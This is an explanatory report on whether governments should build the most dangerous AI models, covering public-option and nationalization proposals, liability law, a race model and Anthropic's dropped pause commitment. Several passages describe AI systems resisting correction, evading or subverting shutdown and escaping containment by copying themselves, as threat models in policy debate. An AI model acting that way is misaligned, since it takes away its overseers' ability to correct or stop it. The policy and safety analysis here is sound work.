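# Should Governments Build the Most Dangerous AI? Public Accountability and Corporate Incentives

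## What would government-run AI development mean?

Government-run AI development means that a body the state owns or directs builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private developers may or may not continue alongside it. The United States has no such body today. Since 2023, economists, security researchers, journalists and senators have called for one, or for steps towards one, for quite different reasons. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, for example, argued in September 2024 that publicly accountable people should be the first to deal with AI systems that might endanger humanity.

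A few companies build nearly all frontier models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. China's leading developers are also private or partly private firms, and the state steers them through registration rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders recall in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the founders of both companies feared the consequences of unrestrained corporate development. OpenAI and Anthropic filed to go public in June 2026.

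Public money paid for much of the early work on neural networks, which universities and government agencies supported for decades before the technique had much commercial value. Then competitive models became too expensive for universities to build. *Build AI by the People, for the People*, a 2023 essay by Schneier and Sanders on Schneier on Security, put the computing cost of a single training run at upward of $100 million. Expertise had also become concentrated in the few firms that could pay, and these firms rented computing power to the start-ups hoping to challenge them. Schneier and Sanders noted that a government could still afford to build a model. But the largest American proposal at the time, a task force's recommendation of $2.6 billion for computing and data, was meant for the research field as a whole and did not include a public developer.

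An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers usually describe two ways AI could cause such a catastrophe. A misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, might act against people and resist correction. Or people might use an obedient system for catastrophic ends, such as making a biological weapon. A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, covers both possibilities, but it also covers much less serious events. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which chatbots do every day, as well as one that subverts its own shutdown. Only the most extreme of these scenarios are existential, and their likelihood is disputed. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, put the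 chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, as the journalist Spencer Ackerman reported in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). Ackerman wonders whether such forecasts serve to inflate the companies' value, and Schneier and Sanders call the pursuit of human-level AI fanciful.

### Forms of state involvement

The table runs from the weakest form to the strongest, judged by how much of the developer's work the state owns or runs.

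| Form | Who employs the developers | Who decides on training | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | The company | The company, within legal limits | The company, unless the law requires approval or lets an official stop it |
| Pre-release access | The company | The company | The company, after government testers have seen the model |
| Equity stake | The company | The company's managers, subject to whatever votes the state's shares carry | The same managers, subject to the same votes |
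| Public option | A public body, for its own models | The public body for its models, companies for theirs | The public body for its models, companies for theirs |
| Contractor-operated laboratory | The contractor | The agency that owns the laboratory | The agency |
| Single centralized project | The state, or companies under its direction | The project's leaders | The government |
| Nationalization | The state or a state-owned company | The state, directly or through a board it appoints | The state or that board |

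Regulation can constrain companies more than its place at the top of the table suggests. A House bill described on Rep. Ted Lieu's website would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or switch off a model. Possible triggers include a model's attempts to evade shutdown, and conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and ban artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms people across most domains, according to Sanders's office. Such a ban would constrain OpenAI far more than a state shareholding would.

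Pre-release access lets a government body test a model before its developer releases it, but gives it no power to block the release. An equity stake makes the state a part owner, but a small stake without special voting rights gives it little beyond a share of any dividends.

A public option is a publicly owned developer that works alongside private ones. Sitaraman was also an early proponent of this idea, co-writing a 2019 newspaper article that called for a public research consortium. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, use the name "public AI" for publicly accessible models that public bodies fund, provide and govern. They imagine a state-run chatbot service, a national agency similar to a health service, or something closer to a library. They argue that an agency that builds models learns things a regulator never will, but concede that a public model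 risks irrelevance unless it is roughly as good as the commercial ones. Dangerous models pose a further difficulty, because the public option exists to widen access, while a laboratory holding a model that could help someone make a pathogen would have to restrict it. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that openness and safety can conflict, and suggest degrees of transparency as a way to address this.

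In a contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns the site and a company, university or nonprofit manages it under contract. Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, works this way, so its scientists are the contractor's employees, not civil servants. A centralized project would put a country's most advanced AI work under one leadership, as the Manhattan Project did for the atomic bomb. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted such a project in 2024, and a commission that advises Congress recommended one the same year. Nationalization transfers a company or its assets to the state, though a nationalized developer could keep its staff, managers and products.

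Employment matters more than share ownership in determining who first encounters a dangerous model. Under regulation, early access or equity stakes, company engineers are still the first to see what a new model can do. At a contractor-operated laboratory, private employees are still first, though they work on government premises and under government orders. A public option puts public employees in that position, but only for the public body's own models. If a private competitor develops a dangerous ability sooner, its staff see it first.

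### The main proposals

In *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the economist Samuel Hammond proposed a public-private joint venture. Officials in the Energy Department or another civilian agency would compel the leading companies to share their plans in confidence and work together on safety. Hammond sorted research into tiers modeled on those for biological laboratories. Ordinary commercial work would continue unchanged. Models somewhat more powerful than the best available at the time would need confidential disclosure, safety tests and outside audits. The riskiest training runs could take place only in government-owned data centers with no connection to outside networks. Company researchers would work there under official oversight, an arrangement similar to staffing at a contractor-operated laboratory.

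Hammond also wanted the government to fund models bigger than any company could profitably build, so that researchers would learn of dangerous abilities years before the market produced them. The cost looked manageable in 2023, when an upper estimate for training GPT-4 was $200 million, compared with $24 billion in today's dollars for the Manhattan Project. Such a program might itself create a hostile system, a risk Hammond accepted because he preferred to encounter one under controlled conditions. This approach depends heavily on containment, the developer's ability to keep a model and its copies inside the systems where it is supposed to run.

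In 2023, Schneier and Sanders wanted a federal program to build reusable models in the public interest, and they described state control of private enterprise as anathema in American political culture. By August 2026, they were proposing to turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies if the companies lost the backing of financial markets. Each company's research and product development would become something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight, while its data centers would operate like regulated local utilities. Researchers' pay would be brought into line with the civil service, which most national laboratories don't require because contractors run them. For anyone worried about existential risk, the plan's weakness is that the state would step in when the companies fail commercially, so a thriving company that was building something dangerous would stay in private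 hands.

Ackerman would nationalize AI companies without waiting for a collapse. In his column of 30 October 2026, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, he called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, and one pointed to the large sums France paid to industry when it nationalized companies in the 1980s. Ackerman replied three days later that the owners should get nothing. He suggested using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president put government orders ahead of private ones. The Act is a poor fit because it currently contains no general power to seize companies. The Fifth Amendment also requires just compensation when the government takes private property.

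### Equity stakes and the "nationalization" clause

President Trump is interested in equity stakes, as reported, but his public remarks have been exploratory. On 5 June 2026 he told reporters that the public could become "a partner with the companies", according to the Miami Herald's *Trump signals interest in US owning stakes in top AI labs*. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that the companies under consideration included OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that the government already held stakes in Intel and IBM, but that no legal mechanism existed for AI companies.

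In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea that each leading AI company give the US government 5 percent of its equity (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). OpenAI's share would have been worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, based on figures in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. On 28 September, TIME interviewers asked Trump whether he would nationalize the frontier developers, and he said no. Asked about shares, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

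In June 2026 Senator Sanders introduced a much larger proposal, a bill for a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, payable in shares. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote those shares and could block decisions it judged harmful. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office promises a first annual dividend of more than $1,000 a person. Half the votes would give the government real power over training and release, whereas a 5 percent gift would make it a minor investor. The companies would still employ the developers.

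The draft bill language on "potential nationalization" came first from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, who introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. The Cairo Review credits it to Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, who became a cosponsor in March 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938*, 2026). That same month she published a draft of nearly 300 pages that, according to Roll Call (2026), includes colleagues' proposals from both parties.

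The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would create a testing program in the Energy Department. Anyone who trained a system with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part, hand over code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request, and pay at least $1 million a day for refusing. The program would also draw up options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. This clause calls for study and gives nobody the power to take over a company, and neither this bill nor Blackburn's version has become law. An analyst at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, wrote in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that the clause was a welcome sign that the senators take superintelligence seriously. The Foundation for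 American Innovation, the think tank that had published Hammond's plan, attacked Blackburn's version in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), partly for its "flirtations" with nationalization.

### Safety, wealth and China

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer treats safety, security, jobs and wealth-sharing as one old argument for central control that returns with each new technology. These motives are easier to judge separately because they call for different powers. Sharing the wealth requires shares and a way to pay dividends. Reducing the risk of extinction requires authority over what developers train, who may use it and when to stop. Rivalry with China calls for faster development and models that the armed forces can rely on.

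These aims can conflict. A government that pays its citizens an AI dividend gains when the companies grow, so its officials acquire some of the commercial incentive that public control was supposed to remove. Sanders's bill has this problem, since the commission could slow the companies down, but the size of households' checks would depend on the companies' value. Hammond's plan and the Hawley-Blumenthal clause are mainly about safety. Trump's remarks about stakes are about wealth and do little to support having public officials handle dangerous models.

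### The United States in December 2026

Private owners still control every American frontier developer, and much of the government's early knowledge of new models depends on voluntary arrangements, including a testing route under a June 2026 executive order and the commitments companies made in September's White House Accord. But state influence is growing. Early in 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over the company's refusal to support mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government later temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model because officials believed users could get around its safeguards, although no settled rule gave anyone the authority to decide. The Cairo Review calls the trend soft nationalization, meaning growing state control over private companies without a change of ownership. It predicts that the government will move from reporting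 and testing to conditions on training and release, and then to classified development in secure facilities. Formal nationalization would become a serious option only if those steps failed or a crisis struck, and disputes over compensation, antitrust and the Constitution would still slow it down.

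## What is the case for public officials meeting dangerous models first?

In September 2024, Sitaraman and Pascal's *The National Security Case for Public AI* made the case for public officials meeting dangerous models first in one paragraph and a footnote. Most of the 24-page paper answers a different argument, common among technology executives, that the United States must rely on its leading AI companies to stay ahead of China and should avoid restraining them. Sitaraman is a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Pascal worked in government for more than a decade, including seven years at the White House. They propose "public AI", meaning a public option for data centers, models and the staff to run them, together with rules for private AI companies like those for railroads and other utilities. They expect this combination to strengthen national security in several ways, such as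 making the government less dependent on a few suppliers, and they present the claim about dangerous models last.

### The argument and its footnote

"If existential risks or emergent properties do materialize", Sitaraman and Pascal write, it "would likely be better" for the first people to deal with such models to be public developers and national security professionals, whom the public can hold to account, than company engineers and executives, whose incentives are mainly economic. They call existential risk a "remote but non-negligible" concern and acknowledge wide disagreement about whether it is possible at all. Because their claim is conditional, a reader who thinks the danger very unlikely could still accept it.

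"Emergent properties" is a much looser condition. The phrase usually refers to unplanned abilities that appear as models grow, and many of these, such as arithmetic, are harmless. The argument makes most sense if the condition covers only unplanned abilities that could cause grave harm.

Timing is also a problem, because nobody knows in advance which model will be dangerous. A government that wants its own people to encounter that model first has to hire them and build their data centers before any danger appears, even though none may ever appear.

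Sitaraman and Pascal give three reasons for preferring public officials to company staff. Officials would most likely work with a "superintelligence" in a closed, classified facility rather than a more open corporate environment, and this could help control and contain it. Companies have commercial reasons to release a model before testing it enough, as the technology industry often did with earlier products. The government also has decades of experience guarding nuclear and cyber weapons, disease samples and state secrets, and Sitaraman and Pascal think it is generally quite good at this.

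Sitaraman and Pascal explain how the public would hold these officials to account in one sentence, in footnote 45. The likely routes include "political appointees managing risks to the president", congressional oversight and media scrutiny. The president chooses political appointees, unlike career civil servants. The wording suggests that appointees would have a reason to prevent a disaster because it would hurt the president politically. Congress can summon officials and cut their budgets, and reporters can expose what officials would prefer to hide. Sitaraman and Pascal mention the courts elsewhere in the paper.

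The three reasons have little to do with accountability. Two of them, secure buildings and long practice with dangerous materials, concern security, and a company could in principle acquire both. The third, about incentives, shows at most that public staff would lack one bad motive. The claim that they would also have a good one depends on a footnote that cites no source.

### The premises

Some of the premises below are only implicit in the paper, but the conclusion needs them.

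| No. | Premise | Kind | Support in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A future model may have abilities that threaten humanity. | Empirical (a forecast) | Warnings from company heads, and a declaration that 28 countries signed in 2023 |
| 2 | The first people to deal with such a model can affect how much harm it does. | Empirical, implicit | None |
| 3 | Public staff would work in a closed, classified facility, which could help contain the model. | Empirical (a forecast) | None |
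| 4 | Commercial incentives will push companies towards release without enough testing or controls. | Empirical | The industry's habit of moving fast and breaking things, with a book on Facebook, Google and Amazon |
| 5 | The government guards dangerous materials and secrets well, and the skill would carry over to AI models. | Empirical, second half implicit | Examples, but no comparison with companies |
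| 6 | Appointees, Congress and the press would make public staff more careful than company staff. | Empirical | Footnote 45 |
| 7 | People who take risks with everyone's lives should answer to the public. | Moral, implicit | None |
| Conclusion | If such a model appears, it would probably be better for public staff to deal with it first. | Judgment | |

The argument does not depend on all of these premises. If classified facilities were no better at containment than corporate ones, the points about incentives and accountability would still favor public staff. But the argument does depend on the premise that early handling makes a difference. That seems plausible for a model that might escape or be stolen during testing, but less plausible for a danger that becomes visible only once millions of people are using the system.

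The moral premise is the only one that evidence about safety records can't settle. Someone might hold that the public should decide whether to risk everyone's lives, even if companies would handle the model just as safely. That view supports public authority over the decision, but an official can have the authority to stop an experiment without running it.

### What the company heads said

For evidence of the danger, Sitaraman and Pascal rely heavily on Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it "to cause large-scale destruction", particularly with biology. Glenn Lockwood, who had moved from government supercomputing to the AI infrastructure business, objects in *A critique of the call for public AI*,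 a point-by-point reply from October 2024, that the testimony doesn't say this.

The words are there, despite his claim, but the context does differ. Amodei was describing medium-term misuse by people. He treated existential risk separately, as a long-term possibility that would come with more autonomous systems. Keeping a model from the public removes much of the danger that a stranger will use it to make a pathogen, whoever does the testing. The testers' skill and caution matter much more if the main danger is a model that acts on its own.

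Amodei also proposed a different policy for the same danger. He wanted the federal standards agency NIST to oversee compulsory safety tests during training and before release, and he thought it natural for government and outside experts to lead the testing for national security threats. Company engineers would still be the first to work with each model. He warned that it is hard to learn everything a system might do without deploying it widely. If he is right, a customer might be the first to encounter a dangerous ability.

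Sitaraman and Pascal then write that some leading figures have "declared" future models too dangerous for private hands. Their source is an April 2024 episode of The Ezra Klein Show, *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*, in which Amodei was more tentative. He thought private control was fine for now, but found it "a little bit wrong" for such power to rest ultimately with companies, and called the concentration undemocratic. He thought the government's role might need serious thought once a model could greatly strengthen a hostile state's weapons, or came close to copying itself and surviving on its own. He guessed this could happen between 2025 and 2028. Companies might then hand over the most dangerous parts of their models and keep selling the rest.

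Klein doubted that investors would allow a handover, because even more money would be at stake by then. Amodei thought a government would have practical difficulty building frontier models under its own hiring rules. Lockwood objects that a podcast makes money from controversial claims and is no authority on AI risk, but the authority here is Amodei, who was speaking against his own company's apparent interest.

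Anthropic and OpenAI have since called for more public authority, though not for public developers. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the government should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI accepts in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, and says the federal government has capabilities that no company can replicate, such as access to classified intelligence. But a power to block deployment takes effect after company staff have built the model and worked with it, so the executives' testimony supports an early role for public officials better than it supports having them meet the model first.

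### Safety research as a public good

Sitaraman and Pascal separately argue that safety research is a public good, meaning that it benefits people whether or not they pay for it. A company that discovers how to make models safer pays for all of the work, but its competitors and the public share the benefit. Companies therefore tend to do less of this research than would be best for everyone. Sitaraman and Pascal conclude that the government should be at the cutting edge of safety research, and that to do this it needs its own frontier models, which public employees and independent nonprofit researchers could build and test.

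The evidence they cite for under-investment is weaker than the theory. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported on Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory's count of academic papers. Safety made up 2 percent of AI research worldwide, and 5 percent of the 172,621 papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021. But the count combines universities with companies, so it can't show that companies neglect safety. It also leaves out research that companies don't publish. And no one has established what the right percentage would be.

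Newer counts differ on safety's share of AI research. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* found that safety papers grew by 312 percent between 2018 and 2023 but still made up about 2 percent of the total, because the rest of the field grew too. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper at three leading machine-learning conferences and found that the share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. The two series aren't directly comparable because definitions of safety vary.

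Lockwood also disagrees with Sitaraman and Pascal about what to conclude from the worried employees who left OpenAI to found Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. Sitaraman and Pascal see the departures as a sign that some firms treat safety as an afterthought. Lockwood replies that private founders and investors dealt with the problem without government help. Neither interpretation helps much in judging whether the total amount of safety research is adequate. Lockwood also thinks a government has no hope of building models that rival those of the largest companies, and would rather see officials work with the industry.

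The public-good argument is sound, but it mainly supports public funding. An agency could pay for safety research at universities, or test models that companies lend it, without being the first to see a dangerous model.

### Lockwood's replies on first encounter

Lockwood answers the three reasons after a disclaimer that he is an expert in neither AI nor policy. He denies that frontier companies are open environments. He says they fear theft by foreign states, and he believes that the places where they train models are at least as secure as classified data centers, but he cites no audit or security standard. Amodei's testimony from the previous year is evidence against this view. He listed cybertheft of trained models as a vulnerability, asked for stringent cybersecurity requirements, and described Anthropic as still moving to implement the practices it recommended to others. But his testimony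 described one company in 2023, and Sitaraman and Pascal offer no evidence for their own side of the comparison.

Protecting a model from spies is also a different task from containing it. A company might guard its buildings and passwords very well and still give a model internet access so that it can do useful work. Containment matters more for a system that could act on its own. A classified network with no outside connection would serve both purposes, though a company could build a similar one.

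On commercial pressure, Lockwood writes that he knows nobody in the industry who plans to release a superintelligence as soon as it exists. He argues that such a system would be so expensive to run that no company would open it to the public. His knowledge of colleagues' plans is weak evidence. His point about expense is an inference, and it would weaken if running costs fell.

Later events give him some support. Mahmood (2026), in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, observed that AI companies no longer give the public access to their best models because those models are so capable of cyberattacks. However, Sitaraman and Pascal made a broader claim about release "without sufficient testing or controls", and a company can wait several months and still test too little. While a company holds a model back, only its own staff can use it, so they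 still meet it first.

Lockwood's best reply concerns the government's security record. He points out that private companies can't compete in the areas Sitaraman and Pascal mention, so the government looks better "because nobody else is on the track". This objection needs no data, because even an excellent record supports the argument only if it is better than what companies would have achieved. Private employees also share the credit and blame for that record, since contractors run both Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, as Lockwood notes elsewhere in the post.

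But his objection may be too sweeping. Sitaraman and Pascal describe these activities as either publicly run or highly regulated, and private organizations handle some dangerous materials, including certain disease samples, under regulation. Public and private handling of those materials could be compared, though neither side does so.

Lockwood is less convincing on accountability. He argues that companies are accountable too, because their share prices generally reflect the harm they do to society. That may deter a company from selling a faulty product, but it is a poor safeguard against an existential catastrophe, because shareholders can lose no more than their investment, while the possible harm to everyone else is unlimited. He is more convincing when he remarks that presidents and members of Congress can also be profit seekers.

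### Public AI alongside private AI

Even if Lockwood is wrong on every point and public staff would handle a dangerous model better, they would still have to get to it before anyone else. Sitaraman and Pascal want public AI to "coexist alongside" private AI, and they reassure critics that it would not prevent or crowd out private investment. Under this or any other public option, a company that was ahead would reach a dangerous model first.

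The expected benefit of having public officials meet a dangerous model first is *p* × *q* × *b*, where *p* is the chance that such a model appears, *q* is the chance that the public program reaches it first, and *b* is the harm that public handling would avoid. Sitaraman and Pascal are cautious about *p* and argue that *b* is large, but they say nothing about *q*. If the public program were one of five equally capable developers, *q* would be one in five, but it would be close to zero if the program lagged well behind.

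Existing programs lag far behind. The National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot that gives researchers computing power and data, depends on donations from the companies themselves, which Sitaraman and Pascal criticize. They also doubt that the $455 million the president requested for an Energy Department initiative would be enough to meet its aims. Lockwood argues that money alone would not close the gap, because the government would struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts.

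The paper's proposed regulations wouldn't ensure that public officials meet dangerous models first either. Sitaraman and Pascal want to separate chip makers, cloud providers and model developers, make them serve all customers on equal terms, and restrict foreign ownership. These rules would make the market more competitive, but none would stop a company from training a dangerous model or require it to hand one over. A more competitive market might even contain more companies capable of building such a model before the government does.

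Hammond's plan dealt with the problem by putting the largest models and the riskiest training runs under government control. Sitaraman and Pascal propose nothing comparable. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025), a follow-up survey of nine governments, again defines public options as resources that coexist with private ones. It cites the 2024 paper when discussing the dangers of depending on companies, but its overview of the benefits of public AI doesn't include officials encountering dangerous models first.

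A smaller public program could still be first in some areas. Officials might train a model on classified weapons data that no company has, and discover abilities that commercial developers would miss. That would be a good reason for the government to do that work itself, but it does not apply to a general-purpose model that becomes dangerous in a company's data center.

### Secrecy and accountability

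Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the United States has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, so they want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for public AI. Lockwood reasonably asks why only public AI should have strict privacy rules, but the larger problem is that these safeguards are meant to protect Americans' rights. Privacy rules that might stop an agency from using AI to watch people would not stop it from running a reckless experiment. Independent overseers might, if they had the expertise and the security clearances, but Sitaraman and Pascal don't describe who they would be or what they could halt.

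The abuses are also a problem for footnote 45, because they took place under a government that already had political appointees, a Congress and a free press.

Secrecy also conflicts with scrutiny. A classified facility is supposed to make public development safer, and media scrutiny is supposed to make it accountable, but reporters can't examine what the government has classified. The more completely officials seal off a dangerous model, the less the public can learn about how they handle it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, raises a similar concern about recent policy, that treating frontier AI as a security matter is hard to reconcile with the debate, disclosure and oversight people expect in ordinary politics. The British and American testing bodies have both shifted their emphasis from safety towards security.

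Classification sacrifices some public accountability, but not all of it. Appointees and members of Congress with access to classified information could still ask questions, leaks happen, and officials might take care because they expect the story to come out eventually. But classification makes exposure less likely and usually later, and exposure after an existential catastrophe would be useless.

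## What do economic incentives push AI companies to do?

Economic incentives give AI companies some reasons to be careful. Customers leave when a product fails, and courts can make the seller pay for the damage. But these pressures weaken as the possible harm grows, and Sitaraman and Pascal's case against company staff concerns the largest harms. Most victims of a very dangerous model would never have dealt with its maker, and the damage could exceed everything the company owns, leaving it unable to pay in full. A company that stops to test also gives its rivals time to get ahead.

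### Harm to outsiders

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, the customer suffers and may cancel. If it helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the customer may be satisfied, while the hospital and its patients bear the loss. The company still collects its fee, so without outside pressure it will spend less on preventing the break-in than the public would want.

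Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company's prospectus has little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus. The imbalance is unsurprising because a prospectus is meant to inform people who might buy shares, and nobody has a similar duty to inform the people who might be harmed.

Executives and shareholders would also die if AI caused human extinction, which gives them a reason for caution, but perhaps not a sufficient one. Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, yet he still runs a company that builds frontier models. Founders can also expect great wealth and influence if things go well, unlike most of the people who share the danger.

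### Damages that nobody could pay

The usual remedy for an externality is tort law, which makes people compensate those they harm. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that current American tort law can't handle catastrophic AI risk, because most of the expected harm lies in scenarios where compensation would be impossible. If humanity went extinct, for example, no court would be left to award damages. In an essay for the magazine Noema, Weil imagines a system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, leaving it what lawyers call judgment-proof. Any additional harm would then make no difference to its finances.

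Suppose a company can earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model early, but the shorter testing adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion. The expected cost is $100 billion, ten times the gain, so a company that had to pay in full would wait. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion and the early release looks profitable.

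Insurance premiums could make a company pay for such risks in advance. But according to Nolan, Anthropic warns investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole insurance industry.

Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm through a failure that could have caused a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. His goal, as stated in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he would also impose strict liability, under which victims need not prove carelessness, and require more insurance as models become more dangerous.

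This would be hard in the invented example. If the early release had a one-in-ten chance of causing a near miss, the punitive damages would have to be $1 trillion, the company's entire value, to cover the $100 billion expected cost. The scheme works better when near misses are common and the catastrophe is less costly.

Weil acknowledges other limits. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he agrees that companies might learn to eliminate the warning incidents without doing much about the underlying danger. In a post for the research group LawAI, he also writes that courts couldn't reasonably hold one laboratory responsible when its progress leads others to hurry.

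Public ownership would not solve the judgment-proof problem by itself. A government has more money than any company, but it couldn't compensate anyone after human extinction either. Public officials would need some other reason to be careful, such as the political accountability that Sitaraman and Pascal describe in their footnote.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study the effect of rivalry. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety precautions, *s*, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with *s* = 0.4 has a 60 percent chance of causing one.

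Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival wins and succeeds, the losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, its rival can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the rival, because that is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the leader's chance of success multiplied by what that success is worth to the rival. The rival therefore gains by undercutting when

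*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

When the leader's safety is above Δ/*e*, the rival cuts its precautions to get ahead, and the leader has to cut its own to stay in front. The cutting can stop once the leader's safety falls to Δ/*e*. Somewhat lower levels can also be stable, so Δ/*e* is the safest stable level. If Δ/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still win. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula.

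For example, suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of *s* = 0.6, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would then be worth almost 0.4 to the rival, while losing would be worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the leader chose *s* = 0.4 instead, winning and losing would each be worth about 0.2 to the rival, so it would have no reason to undercut the leader. The leader would therefore win at *s* = 0.4, which carries a 60 percent chance of disaster.

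The table shows the leader's safety level for other values.

| Leader's lead (Δ) | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

When teams know each other's capabilities, more competitors increase the risk of disaster because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the paper's formulas give an average chance of disaster of two in three with two teams and five in six with five. Knowledge can also increase the risk. With two teams, the chance falls to one in two if neither knows any capabilities, including its own.

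The model leaves out profit. Each team wants to avoid a disaster and would suffer its full harm, yet competition still makes the winner reckless. A public laboratory that hated losing would behave the same way. The model therefore supports having fewer or friendlier rivals more than it supports public ownership. A public option might increase the danger, because adding a third equally capable and competitive team to the model raises the average chance of disaster from two in three to three in four. Putting all American development into one project would remove domestic rivals but not foreign ones.

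These figures aren't forecasts, because the model assumes a single finish line, treats every precaution as a delay, and leaves out customers and courts. In practice, some safety work makes a product easier to sell, and doing it doesn't set a company back in the race. Still, the model predicts that voluntary restraint will be weakest when a company is in a close race with a competitor it distrusts.

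### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of restraint in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

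Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. Longer laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and newer models had appeared by the time they finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. The research organization RAND had judged that it was not currently possible to build security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers.

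Competition was more prominent in other explanations. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported.

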